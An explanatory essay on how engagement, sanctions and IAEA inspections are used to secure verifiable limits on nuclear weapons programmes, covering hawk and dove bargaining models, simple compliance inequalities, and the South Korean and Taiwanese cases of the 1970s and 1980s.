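# Engagement and sanctions as ways to secure verifiable limits on weapons programmes

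## What engagement, sanctions and verifiable limits are

Governments that want another state to limit a weapons programme have two broad means of persuasion short of war. Engagement means negotiating with the state and offering it benefits in return for restraint. Sanctions are economic and political penalties for its conduct. Since the 1970s governments have tried both, often together, on nuclear programmes in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union. They have generally wanted a state that was developing a weapon, or already had one, to accept limits they could check, because they did not trust it.

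### The tools, and how governments mix them

The word "engagement" became popular in the early 1980s, during the controversy over the Reagan administration's "constructive engagement" with South Africa, and has been used loosely ever since. Haass and O'Sullivan, in *Terms of Engagement* (2000), point out that a government engages other states whenever it deals with them, so the term has to mean more than not isolating a state. They reserve it for strategies that depend to a significant degree on positive incentives. Engagement over a weapons programme means sustained negotiation with the state that runs it, usually offering benefits in return for limits.

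Those benefits, called inducements, can be economic, such as loans, fuel, export credits or access to technology, or political, such as diplomatic recognition or a summit. A security assurance, which is a promise not to attack the state or to respect its borders, can matter more than money to a government that wants nuclear weapons because it feels threatened. Haass and O'Sullivan also distinguish conditional engagement, a negotiated exchange with a government, from unconditional engagement, which doesn't explicitly expect anything in return and generally works through civil society or business. Almost all weapons agreements are of the conditional kind.

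Trade sanctions block exports to the target or imports from it, and financial sanctions freeze its assets or shut its banks out of foreign payment systems. Secondary sanctions penalise firms or banks in third countries that do business with the target. Cortright and Lopez, in *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, give the example of the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, with which the US Congress penalised foreign companies that invested in Iran. These penalties hurt a firm only if it needs something from the country imposing them. The Clinton administration refrained from sanctioning Chinese suppliers partly because the companies neither traded with the United States nor received its assistance.

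A threat of sanctions counts as well. If a government gives way to the threat, the policy has succeeded even though no sanctions were imposed, and a historian who lists sanctions episodes may miss the case.

Governments sometimes impose sanctions for reasons other than getting an agreement. Davenport (2025), reviewing the book *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, highlights four aims from its chapter on China and India: to demonstrate a response, deter future action, constrain a programme, or coerce a state into changing course. The difference between constraint and coercion matters most here. Sanctions can constrain a programme by depriving it of money and parts, even if the target government never agrees to anything. Coercion works only if that government decides to change course, and it has little reason to accept limits unless it believes the sanctions will then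 end.

Military force should be counted as a separate tool rather than as a very severe sanction. An air strike destroys buildings and machines but does not by itself produce a commitment, and it can lead to inspectors losing access. Since the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, Iran has allowed almost no inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspection body. Iran told the agency that the security situation ruled out even talks on resuming them, the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported from a confidential IAEA paper.

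Policies seldom rely on engagement or sanctions alone. Lifting a sanction is itself an inducement, so most negotiations with a sanctioned state involve both. In 1994 the United States campaigned for multilateral sanctions on North Korea, found limited support among North Korea's neighbours, considered bombing, and then signed an agreement that offered fuel oil and new reactors. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after years of UN and US sanctions, years of talks, the seizure of a shipment of nuclear equipment at sea, and the invasion of Iraq. Classifying such cases as either "sanctions" or "engagement" assumes which one produced the outcome.

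### What a nuclear limit restricts

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and for most states producing that material is the hardest part of building one. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. An enrichment plant, now usually rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, raises that share to 3–5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

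Limits on a nuclear programme apply to physical things and activities, such as the number of centrifuges running, the level to which they enrich uranium, the amount of material stored, the operation of a reactor and the reprocessing of its fuel. A limit on plutonium production leaves uranium enrichment open, and vice versa. North Korea's 1994 agreement froze its plutonium production, but in 2002 evidence surfaced of an undisclosed programme to enrich uranium.

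The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which its Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in processing. The agency pairs it with a conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components for a bomb.

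| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

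Significant quantities of uranium are measured by the uranium-235 they contain, not by total weight. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks, according to Kelly's (2026) Reuters report, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

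The thresholds began as numerical goals that an advisory group proposed to the IAEA in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the agency adopted the lower figure, he argues, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget he considers chronically too small. Money and politics therefore help to keep the IAEA's figure at 8 kg. Inspections still have value, but finding that no significant quantity is missing gives less assurance than finding that no bomb's worth is missing.

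Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. It depends on the size and enrichment of the state's existing uranium stock, and on the number and efficiency of its centrifuges. Conversion time starts only when the state has the material, so a state with a breakout time of two weeks would need longer than that to build a bomb, because it would still have to make the metal components and assemble a working device.

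A limit is verifiable only if outsiders can detect a significant breach in time to respond, so the time to detect a breach plus the time to respond must be less than the breakout time. If inspectors visit once a month and the breakout time is two weeks, the state could complete a breakout between visits. With a breakout time of a year, the same monthly visits would leave other governments about eleven months to act. Negotiators can therefore make a limit more verifiable by improving inspection or by shrinking the programme, and more of one can make up for less of the other. This assumes that the state would use plants the inspectors know about.

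### Declared sites and hidden ones

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that a state does not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. As in an audit, the state reports what it holds and where, and inspectors count items, take measurements and compare the results with the records. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities.

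The IAEA's glossary also lists ways to cheat. An operator could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, or take small amounts over many months and hide them within the measurement error of a plant that handles powders and liquids. To guard against such methods, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, used almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) took these totals from a video the agency showed at a symposium in Vienna in November 2026.

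None of this detects an undeclared plant. The system's designers had assumed that most states could not build a separate, secret fuel cycle and that one would be easy to spot anyway, so a cheat would probably take material from a declared facility. Iraq proved them wrong, as Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, explains in *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency learned from Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s that its checks on declared material had worked well but that it was poorly equipped to detect undeclared material.

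The remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that brings one into force must supply information on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, collect environmental samples beyond declared locations, which can reveal traces of nuclear work that the records omit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice for a location outside the declared sites, but can give as little as two hours for certain inspections at declared facilities.

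These powers are substantial but have gaps. Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?* stresses that the Protocol does not authorise "anytime, anywhere" inspections. A state that is "unable" to give access to an undeclared location need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency's requirements at nearby locations or by other means, so in practice it could keep inspectors out of a military site.

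Not every state accepts the Protocol. On 30 June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Even where the Protocol applies, the agency must finish a long evaluation before it can reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, including any the state might have hidden. For 2024 the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For 61 others it could vouch only for declared material. Because the evaluation takes so long, this does not put those 61 under suspicion, but it suggests how much harder it is to rule out hidden material than to account for declared material.

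### Four outcomes that debates run together

People who argue over whether a policy "worked" often have different results in mind. A programme can slow without any agreement. Cortright and Lopez write that technology sanctions made nuclear development harder and more expensive for India and Pakistan, but both countries went on to test weapons.

A state can also agree to limits that nobody has yet checked. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that complying with it required inspections. Kelly reports that two days earlier an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let inspectors in.

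Confirmation by inspectors is a further step that depends on access. In a joint statement of June 2026, four Western governments noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared Iranian material it had been unable to verify, including some 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The agency could not determine what had happened to the material and had not shown that Iran diverted it.

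Even limits that inspectors have confirmed may not last. Monitors verified North Korea's plutonium freeze after 1994. When the dispute over uranium enrichment broke out in 2002, the United States stopped delivering fuel, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and resumed reprocessing. Sanctions can slow a programme, and talks can produce a signed agreement, without either securing a lasting, verified limit.

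### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the cases comparable.

- What did the other states demand? Haass and O'Sullivan argue that engagement works best for modest goals, meaning those a regime does not see as a threat to its survival. A demand that bundles the weapons programme with terrorism or human rights also leaves the target unsure which concession would buy relief.
- What did they offer, and did it arrive? A single payment gives a state little reason to keep complying and some reason to ask for more, whereas regular fuel deliveries give it something to lose. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Davenport observes, the lifting of sanctions alone did not bring Iran the economic benefits it had expected.
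- Could the pressure credibly be lifted? Davenport judges that the US withdrawal from that deal in 2018, despite Iran's compliance, damaged the credibility of later promises of relief.
- What could inspectors see? Access to declared sites, access under an Additional Protocol and no access at all support very different claims about the same programme.
- What happened to the programme in numbers? Kilograms of material, centrifuges in operation and warheads removed are harder to argue with than a communiqué.

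Even good answers to all five questions do not show what caused the result, because nobody can observe the same country in the same years under a different policy. In the Libyan case, Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war in Iraq. Flynt Leverett, who had handled the Middle East at the National Security Council in the same administration, said the war was not the driving force and pointed to diplomacy. Evidence about timing and motive can make one account more plausible than the other, but it cannot show what Libya would have done under sanctions and talks without the invasion of Iraq.

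The other difficulty is that the states that face years of sanctions tend to be the most determined. A government that cares little for its weapons programme may drop it after a private warning or a modest offer. Sanctions will then have a poor record even if they do some good, much as intensive-care wards have high death rates. Researchers call this selection, and correcting for it means comparing many states, including those that gave way to a threat.

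The same sorting can make engagement look more effective than it is. Haass and O'Sullivan list South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan among the states that American encouragement and incentives helped to steer away from nuclear weapons, and Iran and Iraq among the failures. Their explanation is that Iran and Iraq, unlike most of the others, presumably thought such weapons essential to their survival. If so, part of the difference between the two groups existed before anyone offered incentives.

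## How hawks and doves model the bargaining

Hawks and doves disagree first about why a government wants the weapon. Hawks think it wants the weapon for what the weapon would let it do, and will carry on until the programme does it more harm than good. Doves think it wants the weapon because it is afraid, and that pressure gives it more to fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out both views, which he called deterrence and the spiral model, as rival accounts of how wars start in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, restates them side by side.

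In both accounts, a government misjudges its rival, and a concession or punishment meant to improve the rival's behaviour makes it worse. The two prescriptions are opposites, so a government that picks the wrong model can increase the danger it meant to reduce. According to the handout, carrots and sticks would both work in some situations, and neither would work in others.

### The deterrence model

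Suppose a government offers fuel or trade in return for a freeze on another state's weapons programme. In the deterrence model, the target concludes that the programme frightened the government into making the offer. It then asks for more and threatens to resume work if refused. This can end in war, because the target may ignore a final warning from a government that has given way several times. Some concessions also strengthen the target, so that it can later take what it once had to ask for. For example, it can spend money released by sanctions relief on centrifuges as well as medicine.

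Hawks want sanctions to make the weapons programme too damaging for the target to continue. Chaitkin, in *Negotiation and Strategy*, describes this as the punishment model, in which sanctions work if they credibly and sustainably inflict harm greater than the target's expected gains. The original version measured that harm by lost national income. In the 1990s, embargoes on Iraq and Haiti caused humanitarian disasters while the leaders shielded themselves, so governments turned to targeted sanctions, which freeze the assets of particular officials or stop them travelling. The logic stayed the same, but the model now measured harm to the leaders themselves.

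Some hawks go further and argue that the target's aims rule out a lasting bargain. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States hopes arms control will stabilise. *Confronting Iran* (Pompeo, 2018) placed Iran and North Korea at the head of a class of "outlaw regimes". If a government's ambitions really are that strong, inducements won't secure a limit, and neither will sanctions unless they hurt the government more than its ambitions are worth to it. A hawk can accept that, since sanctions may still constrain the programme without an agreement.

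### The spiral model

In the spiral model, the target arms because it feels threatened. Sanctions from the states it fears confirm that fear, so it works harder on the weapon. The sanctioning government then decides that its first penalties were too mild and adds more. According to the MIT handout, this happens because leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe the other side forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this. They therefore mistake a frightened reaction for malice, or for a test of their nerve.

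Nincic (2006), in *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, looks for the mechanism inside the target country. He rejects the assumption that a government's motives are fixed and that sanctions merely weigh against them. Even people who dislike their government may rally to it when foreigners attack it, and the government can brand its opponents as foreign agents. Shortages enrich smugglers and producers who no longer compete with imports, so these groups want the confrontation to continue. Nincic also draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A government may therefore value a half-finished programme that foreigners are trying to take away more than it did when the programme was only a plan.

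The remedy is to reduce the fear in steps. During the Cold War the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method he called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small conciliatory move without waiting for a bargain, invites a response, and makes larger moves if the response comes. Each move has to be small enough to leave that side safe if its rival does nothing. Nincic discusses this alongside Robert Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind. Axelrod found it the best way to sustain cooperation between adversaries who expect to keep dealing with each other. Tit-for-tat punishes as well as rewards, so a government following it would stop making concessions once the other side cheated.

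Nincic distinguishes two uses of inducements. A "trading carrot" is offered in exchange for a particular concession and leaves the target's motives unchanged. A "catalytic carrot" changes those motives, for instance by opening trade that benefits people with an interest in good foreign relations. He expects catalytic carrots to work mainly when a government is losing its old supporters and needs new ones. This is much narrower than the claim that engagement works in general, and to apply it, foreign officials must judge how a closed government's domestic support is shifting.

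### When the target complies

Both models fit into one inequality. It is an illustration rather than a result from the research literature, and its units are arbitrary.

| Term | Meaning | Hawks | Doves |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of continued sanctions to the target's leaders | Raise it with wider, better enforced sanctions | Limit it, so as not to feed the fear |
| b | Value of the inducements | Keep it small, to avoid rewarding the programme | Raise it with fuel, trade or recognition |
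| r | Chance that relief and inducements arrive and last | Expect a target in enough pain to take the risk | Raise it by narrowing demands and keeping promises |
| v | Value of the programme, including the political cost of giving it up | Treat it as largely fixed | Lower it with security assurances |
| e | Danger of being inspected | Accept a high danger as the price of certainty | Lower it with restricted access or neutral inspectors |

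A target that defies keeps the programme and suffers the sanctions, so its payoff is v − c.

A target that complies gives up its programme and bears the danger of inspection, e. The sanctions end with probability r, and the target then receives b. They continue with probability 1 − r, and the target then bears c, the loss from having given up the programme while still under sanctions. Its expected payoff is r × b − (1 − r) × c − e.

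It complies if the second payoff is larger than the first. Adding c to both and rearranging gives:

**r × (c + b) > v + e**

Sanctions are a reason to comply only to the extent that complying would end them. If r is zero, no level of c is high enough to induce compliance.

Suppose v is 6, and b and e are zero. If sanctions cost the target 8 and the chance of relief is 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than 6, so the target complies. If the sanctioning side then raises the cost to 12 in a way that cuts the chance of relief to 0.4, the result is 4.8 and the target defies, even though the sanctions cost it 50 per cent more. A government that watched only the cost would probably conclude that it had to press harder still. But a 50 per cent increase in c makes compliance more likely only if r falls by less than a third.

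Pressure can also backfire by raising v. With c at 12 and r still at 0.8, the left-hand side is 9.6, well above 6. But if the sanctions persuade the leaders that only a bomb will save them, and v rises to 10, they defy, as the spiral model predicts. Inducements can also raise v, which is the danger the deterrence model identifies. If a payment convinces the target that the programme will bring in more payments, the programme becomes more valuable to keep.

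Outsiders can't observe any of these terms directly. Jervis pointed out in *Deterrence and Perception* that people sometimes disagree even about what counts as harm, so what one side intends as punishment may be a reward to the other. Trade sanctions come close to this when officials control the smuggling and profit from it. Chaitkin argues that trade sanctions leave more room for such profits than financial sanctions do, especially in autocracies, so leaders lose less by defying them. He also criticises the punishment model for neglecting what leaders lose by conceding. They have to placate supporters who stood to gain from the policy, and their standing abroad falls. These losses are part of v in the inequality, so a sender who counts only the military value of the programme will underestimate v.

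### Why more pressure can make relief less believable

Stronger sanctions do not obviously make relief less likely, so the fall in r in that example needs an explanation. One explanation is what Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the assurance dilemma: actions that make a threat more believable can make the promise to withdraw it less believable.

Bundled demands are part of the difficulty. In the 1980s, as sanctions against apartheid grew, South Africa's leaders expected that concessions on the nuclear programme would not bring sanctions relief. Pauly attributes the failure of pressure over the programme largely to that expectation.

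Coalitions add to the doubt about whether sanctions will be lifted. A government recruits allies and legislators to make its sanctions effective, and some of them want more from the target than it does. Law can have the same effect. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. This kind of restriction shows that the sanctions are not a bluff, but it also means the president can no longer promise on his own authority to end them.

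A concession may also raise new suspicions, since a state that admits to a secret laboratory might persuade its opponents that it has others. Pauly suggests that the opponents can ease the state's fear of this by showing it what they already know, so that confessing gives away nothing new. He also suggests attaching separate penalties to separate demands, and showing that potential spoilers inside the coalition are under control.

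Pauly describes a concession as a gamble, and argues that targets will accept a greater risk of being punished anyway if the threatened punishment is severe. The inequality implies the same. With v at 6 and the other terms at zero, the target needs r above 0.75 to concede when sanctions cost 8, but only above 0.5 when they cost 12. Hawks are therefore right that enough pain can make up for some distrust, but they and doves disagree about whether distrust grows faster than the pain.

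Jervis made the same point about Iran in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the United States needed to make credible threats and credible promises at the same time rather than alternate between them. Washington has not always followed that advice. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy* describes how the United States struck Iran while Oman was mediating between the two governments.

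### Promises that power can undo

Even a sincere promise of relief may not last, because a deal can change what each side is able to do. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), a starting point for much later work on bargaining, starts from the observation that war brings losses to both sides. If two governments could foresee the outcome, both would usually do better to agree to it without fighting. One reason they may fail to agree is a commitment problem, in which a settlement would benefit both but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

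Disarmament invites this problem because the weapon or programme is often what gave the target its bargaining power. Once it is gone, the other side can make new demands. Pauly gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938. In the inequality, r covers both the immediate delivery of relief and its later reversal. Pauly thinks targets worry more about immediate delivery, because a state that expects no relief gains nothing by conceding, while one that expects a few years of relief may still find the deal worthwhile.

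Spaniel (2019) offers doves a partial answer. In his model, a state that could build nuclear weapons at moderate cost receives concessions worth about as much as the programme and accepts them at once. The other side keeps making concessions because the state would start building if they stopped, so no treaty or court has to enforce the bargain.

This works only while the target can restart its programme. A freeze that leaves its machines and scientists in place protects it against a broken promise of relief, so r is higher, but would also let it break its own promise more quickly. Complete dismantlement reassures the other governments but leaves the target with little means of holding them to their word.

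### When a deal is worth the risk

The other governments face a gamble of their own. Let q be the chance that the target will keep a deal. If it does, they gain something compared with carrying on without one. If it cheats, they lose something: time, money, and perhaps a sanctions coalition that will be hard to rebuild. A deal is worth making when

**q × gain > (1 − q) × loss**

which means that q must be greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). With a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. A hawk who puts the chance of compliance at a half should refuse. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss to 2, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 7, about 0.29, and the same hawk should accept without having become any more trusting.

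Much of the argument between hawks and doves is therefore about what happens without a deal. Someone who expects sanctions to keep the programme small sees little to gain from an agreement. If the gain is 2 and the loss 10, q has to exceed 0.83 for signing to be worthwhile. Someone who expects the programme to grow under sanctions will put the gain much higher, so the two can disagree about whether to sign even if they agree about the target's honesty.

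Inspection can raise q as well as reducing the loss, since cheating pays less when it is likely to come to light. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the decision to cheat. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a state will refrain from secret arming when

**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding arms costs and conflict, and the other side can use it to reward compliance. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, which happens if inspectors catch the effort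 or the weapon appears.

In an invented example, λ = 0.2, S = 5, G = 16 and k = 0.2. The temptation is 3.2 − 0.2 = 3 and the expected penalty is 1 + 4τ, so τ, the probability of detecting cheating, must be at least 0.5. If spies and satellites alone would give a probability of 0.3, the deal can hold only if the target cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors who raise it to 0.6.

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement a closed deal if it relies on spies and satellites, and an open deal if it needs the target's cooperation. The great powers could limit battleships between the world wars without inspectors because large hulls take years to build and are hard to hide. A small activity that resembles ordinary civilian work needs much closer monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, discuss a related difficulty, which is that governments want to restrict a technology's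 military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

### Inspections that expose the inspected state

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, governments could simply inspect until τ was high enough. Some level of access would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and a state that intended to comply would have no reason to refuse it.

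Inspectors may also discover where a government keeps its air defences, how few shells it has, or how its leader's bodyguards work. A rival could use this information in an attack or a coup, and the more it learns, the more tempted it may be to break the deal itself. An open agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter the inspected state from cheating and secure enough to deter the inspecting state from exploiting what it sees. In the numerical example, the deal needs a τ of at least 0.5. If any τ above 0.4 would expose the target to attack, no level of inspection would make the deal work. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, with the same main results.

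In the compliance inequality this danger is e. Closer inspection cuts the other governments' loss and so lowers the q they need, but it raises e for the target. With c at 8, r at 0.8 and v at 6, the target complied by a margin of only 0.4, so an e of 1 is enough to make it refuse. An inducement worth 1 would make it comply again, since 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is more than 7. Doves can therefore argue for inducements without relying on goodwill, because inducements can compensate the target for the risk of inspection.

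The size of the trade-off depends on what is limited and where the work takes place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing fissile material takes a few large plants. Weapons work can go on at many military bases and pass for conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to enter more places and see more secrets. A closed dictatorship whose army runs its nuclear plants also has more to fear from inspectors than a country with a free press and civilian operators.

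A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq gave Saddam Hussein reason to distrust inspectors. Negotiators can also redesign the inspection to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

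The trade-off also weakens the inference, common among hawks, that a state refusing inspectors has a weapon to hide. An innocent state may refuse because it fears an attack. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman, relying on later research in captured Iraqi records, attribute it to fear for the regime's security. Refusal should still make other governments more suspicious, but less than if every innocent state welcomed inspection.

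### How far the programme has got

The terms of the bargain change as the programme advances. In an early model by Bas and Coe, if there is no deal, the other state watches the programme with imperfect information and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Chance discoveries can therefore lead to a crisis, a surprise bomb, or a war over a programme that was less advanced than it looked.

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe then ask when a deal could prevent this. They find that agreements are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is close to success, and least likely in between. Sanctions can enforce an early deal. The threat of immediate conflict backs a late one, but that deal must still offer the target more. Deals may be least likely at the intermediate stage because the programme has become too valuable for sanctions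 to stop but is not yet close enough to a bomb to make a threat of attack believable.

This result is awkward for both camps. If the target expects a generous late offer, it will refuse a modest early one and keep building. Hawks can argue that rewarding advanced programmes encourages states to advance them, while doves can answer that waiting for sanctions to work means conceding more in the end. Bas and Coe also conclude that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without it, so in their model the agreement that doves favour depends on a danger that hawks usually emphasise.

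Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, looks at the half-built capability from the target's side. A state that can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium can demand benefits for stopping short of a bomb. It needs enough capability to make its threat to build one believable, but too much makes its promise to stop less credible, because a mature programme's facilities, staff and political backers make it hard to shut down. Volpe therefore argues that more capability brings diminishing returns in bargaining. Pauly treats this as the assurance dilemma in reverse, with the proliferating state's threat undermining its own promise.

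In Bas and Coe's account, a state that gets close to a bomb can obtain a more generous deal, whereas in Volpe's, going further makes a bargain harder to strike. Both effects could operate at once, since other governments may be willing to offer more for a promise they believe less. In terms of the sender's threshold, an advanced programme increases the gain from a deal that holds, but it can lower q and increase the loss from one that doesn't.

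### What each side has trouble explaining

The deterrence model doesn't easily explain governments that endure severe penalties for years without giving way. According to studies that Pauly cites, American threats of all kinds have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Nincic points to decades of pressure on Cuba and North Korea. Hawks reply that these governments were unusually determined, or that enforcement was poor. This is somewhat persuasive, but if hawks said it after every failure, no outcome would ever count against the model. Nuclear cases give them better evidence. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme with threats of sanctions or force, and finds that 15 won a concession. But he includes temporary and partial steps, such as closing a facility, so the count doesn't show that pressure produced lasting, verified limits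 in all 15 cases. He also attributes part of the success to the care governments took to make their promises of relief believable.

The hard case for doves is a government that accepts the benefits and continues its weapons programme. Fear can explain some of this, since a frightened state might keep a secret programme as insurance, but so can ambition, and outsiders see the same centrifuges in either case. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera argues that Jervis stunted research on spirals by failing to spell out their elements. He separates spirals by cause because different causes need different solutions. Doves can reply that their policy doesn't require trust. Graduated reciprocation starts with small steps, and tit-for-tat stops the benefits once someone detects cheating.

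In the MIT handout, which model applies depends on what the other state is like. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state will read a concession as weakness. Conciliation is safer with a state that wants to keep what it has, or that sincerely believes its claims are legitimate. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think its threats won the concession. These conditions are sensible, but they depend mostly on the target's intentions, which are what hawks and doves disagree about.

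The sender can learn something from the response to a small exchange. If it would gain 2 from the exchange and lose only 1, the exchange is worth making when q is above one third. But the low stakes limit what the sender learns, because a government planning to cheat has good reason to honour small exchanges and wait for one in which cheating would bring it a weapon.

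## South Korea, Taiwan and the statistical record

In the mid-1970s the United States threatened two allies, South Korea and Taiwan, over their nuclear programmes, and both gave way. Paul (1996), in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*, lists eleven disputes between 1974 and 1990 in which governments used sanctions over nuclear safeguards. He counts only these two as clear successes.

### Two allies that gave way

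President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 of the American troops who protected his country from North Korea. He planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have given South Korea a source of plutonium. The United States demanded that he cancel the purchase, threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's second power reactor, and warned him that the alliance was at risk. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also pressed him to cancel. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

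Taiwan already had a Canadian research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, and it was working on reprocessing. Under American pressure, its government promised in September 1976 not to do any reprocessing, and in 1977 Washington pressed it to dismantle the equipment as well. Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and relied on the United States for weapons, reactor fuel and protection from China.

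In terms of the compliance inequality, sanctions would have badly hurt both governments, and both had good reason to believe they would avoid them by complying. The United States only had to keep lending, supplying and defending as before, which it had its own Cold War reasons to do. It did not have to persuade Congress or a coalition to lift sanctions.

The threat could still have backfired, since Park wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection. If he had concluded that the troops would leave whatever he did, threatening the alliance would have given him another reason to build one. In a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the early American threats but carried on because it feared abandonment in any case or thought it could hide the work.

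Outsiders could easily check that South Korea had given up the French plant, because France would have had to build it. South Korea had joined the NPT in 1975, so the IAEA inspected its declared material. Those inspections missed secret experiments in which South Korean scientists separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000. South Korea disclosed the experiments in 2004, after bringing an Additional Protocol into force. They had produced less than a gram of each material, far too little for a weapon.

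Taiwan kept its promise less well. The IAEA inspected its facilities and American experts visited, but in the 1980s Taiwan secretly resumed work on reprocessing. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, had been informing the CIA, and he fled to the United States in January 1988. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut the research reactor, and Taiwan complied that year. This second round of pressure succeeded partly because Chang had revealed work that the inspectors had missed.

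### What Miller counted

South Korea and Taiwan could be lucky exceptions to the poor record of sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record looks poor because sanctions succeed mostly by deterring states before anyone imposes them. He finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but have not halted programmes already under way.

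In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off aid to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Before then, a government could reasonably expect Washington to overlook an ally's programme. If Miller is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged weapons programmes more once the laws made the threat of sanctions credible. He tests this with a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

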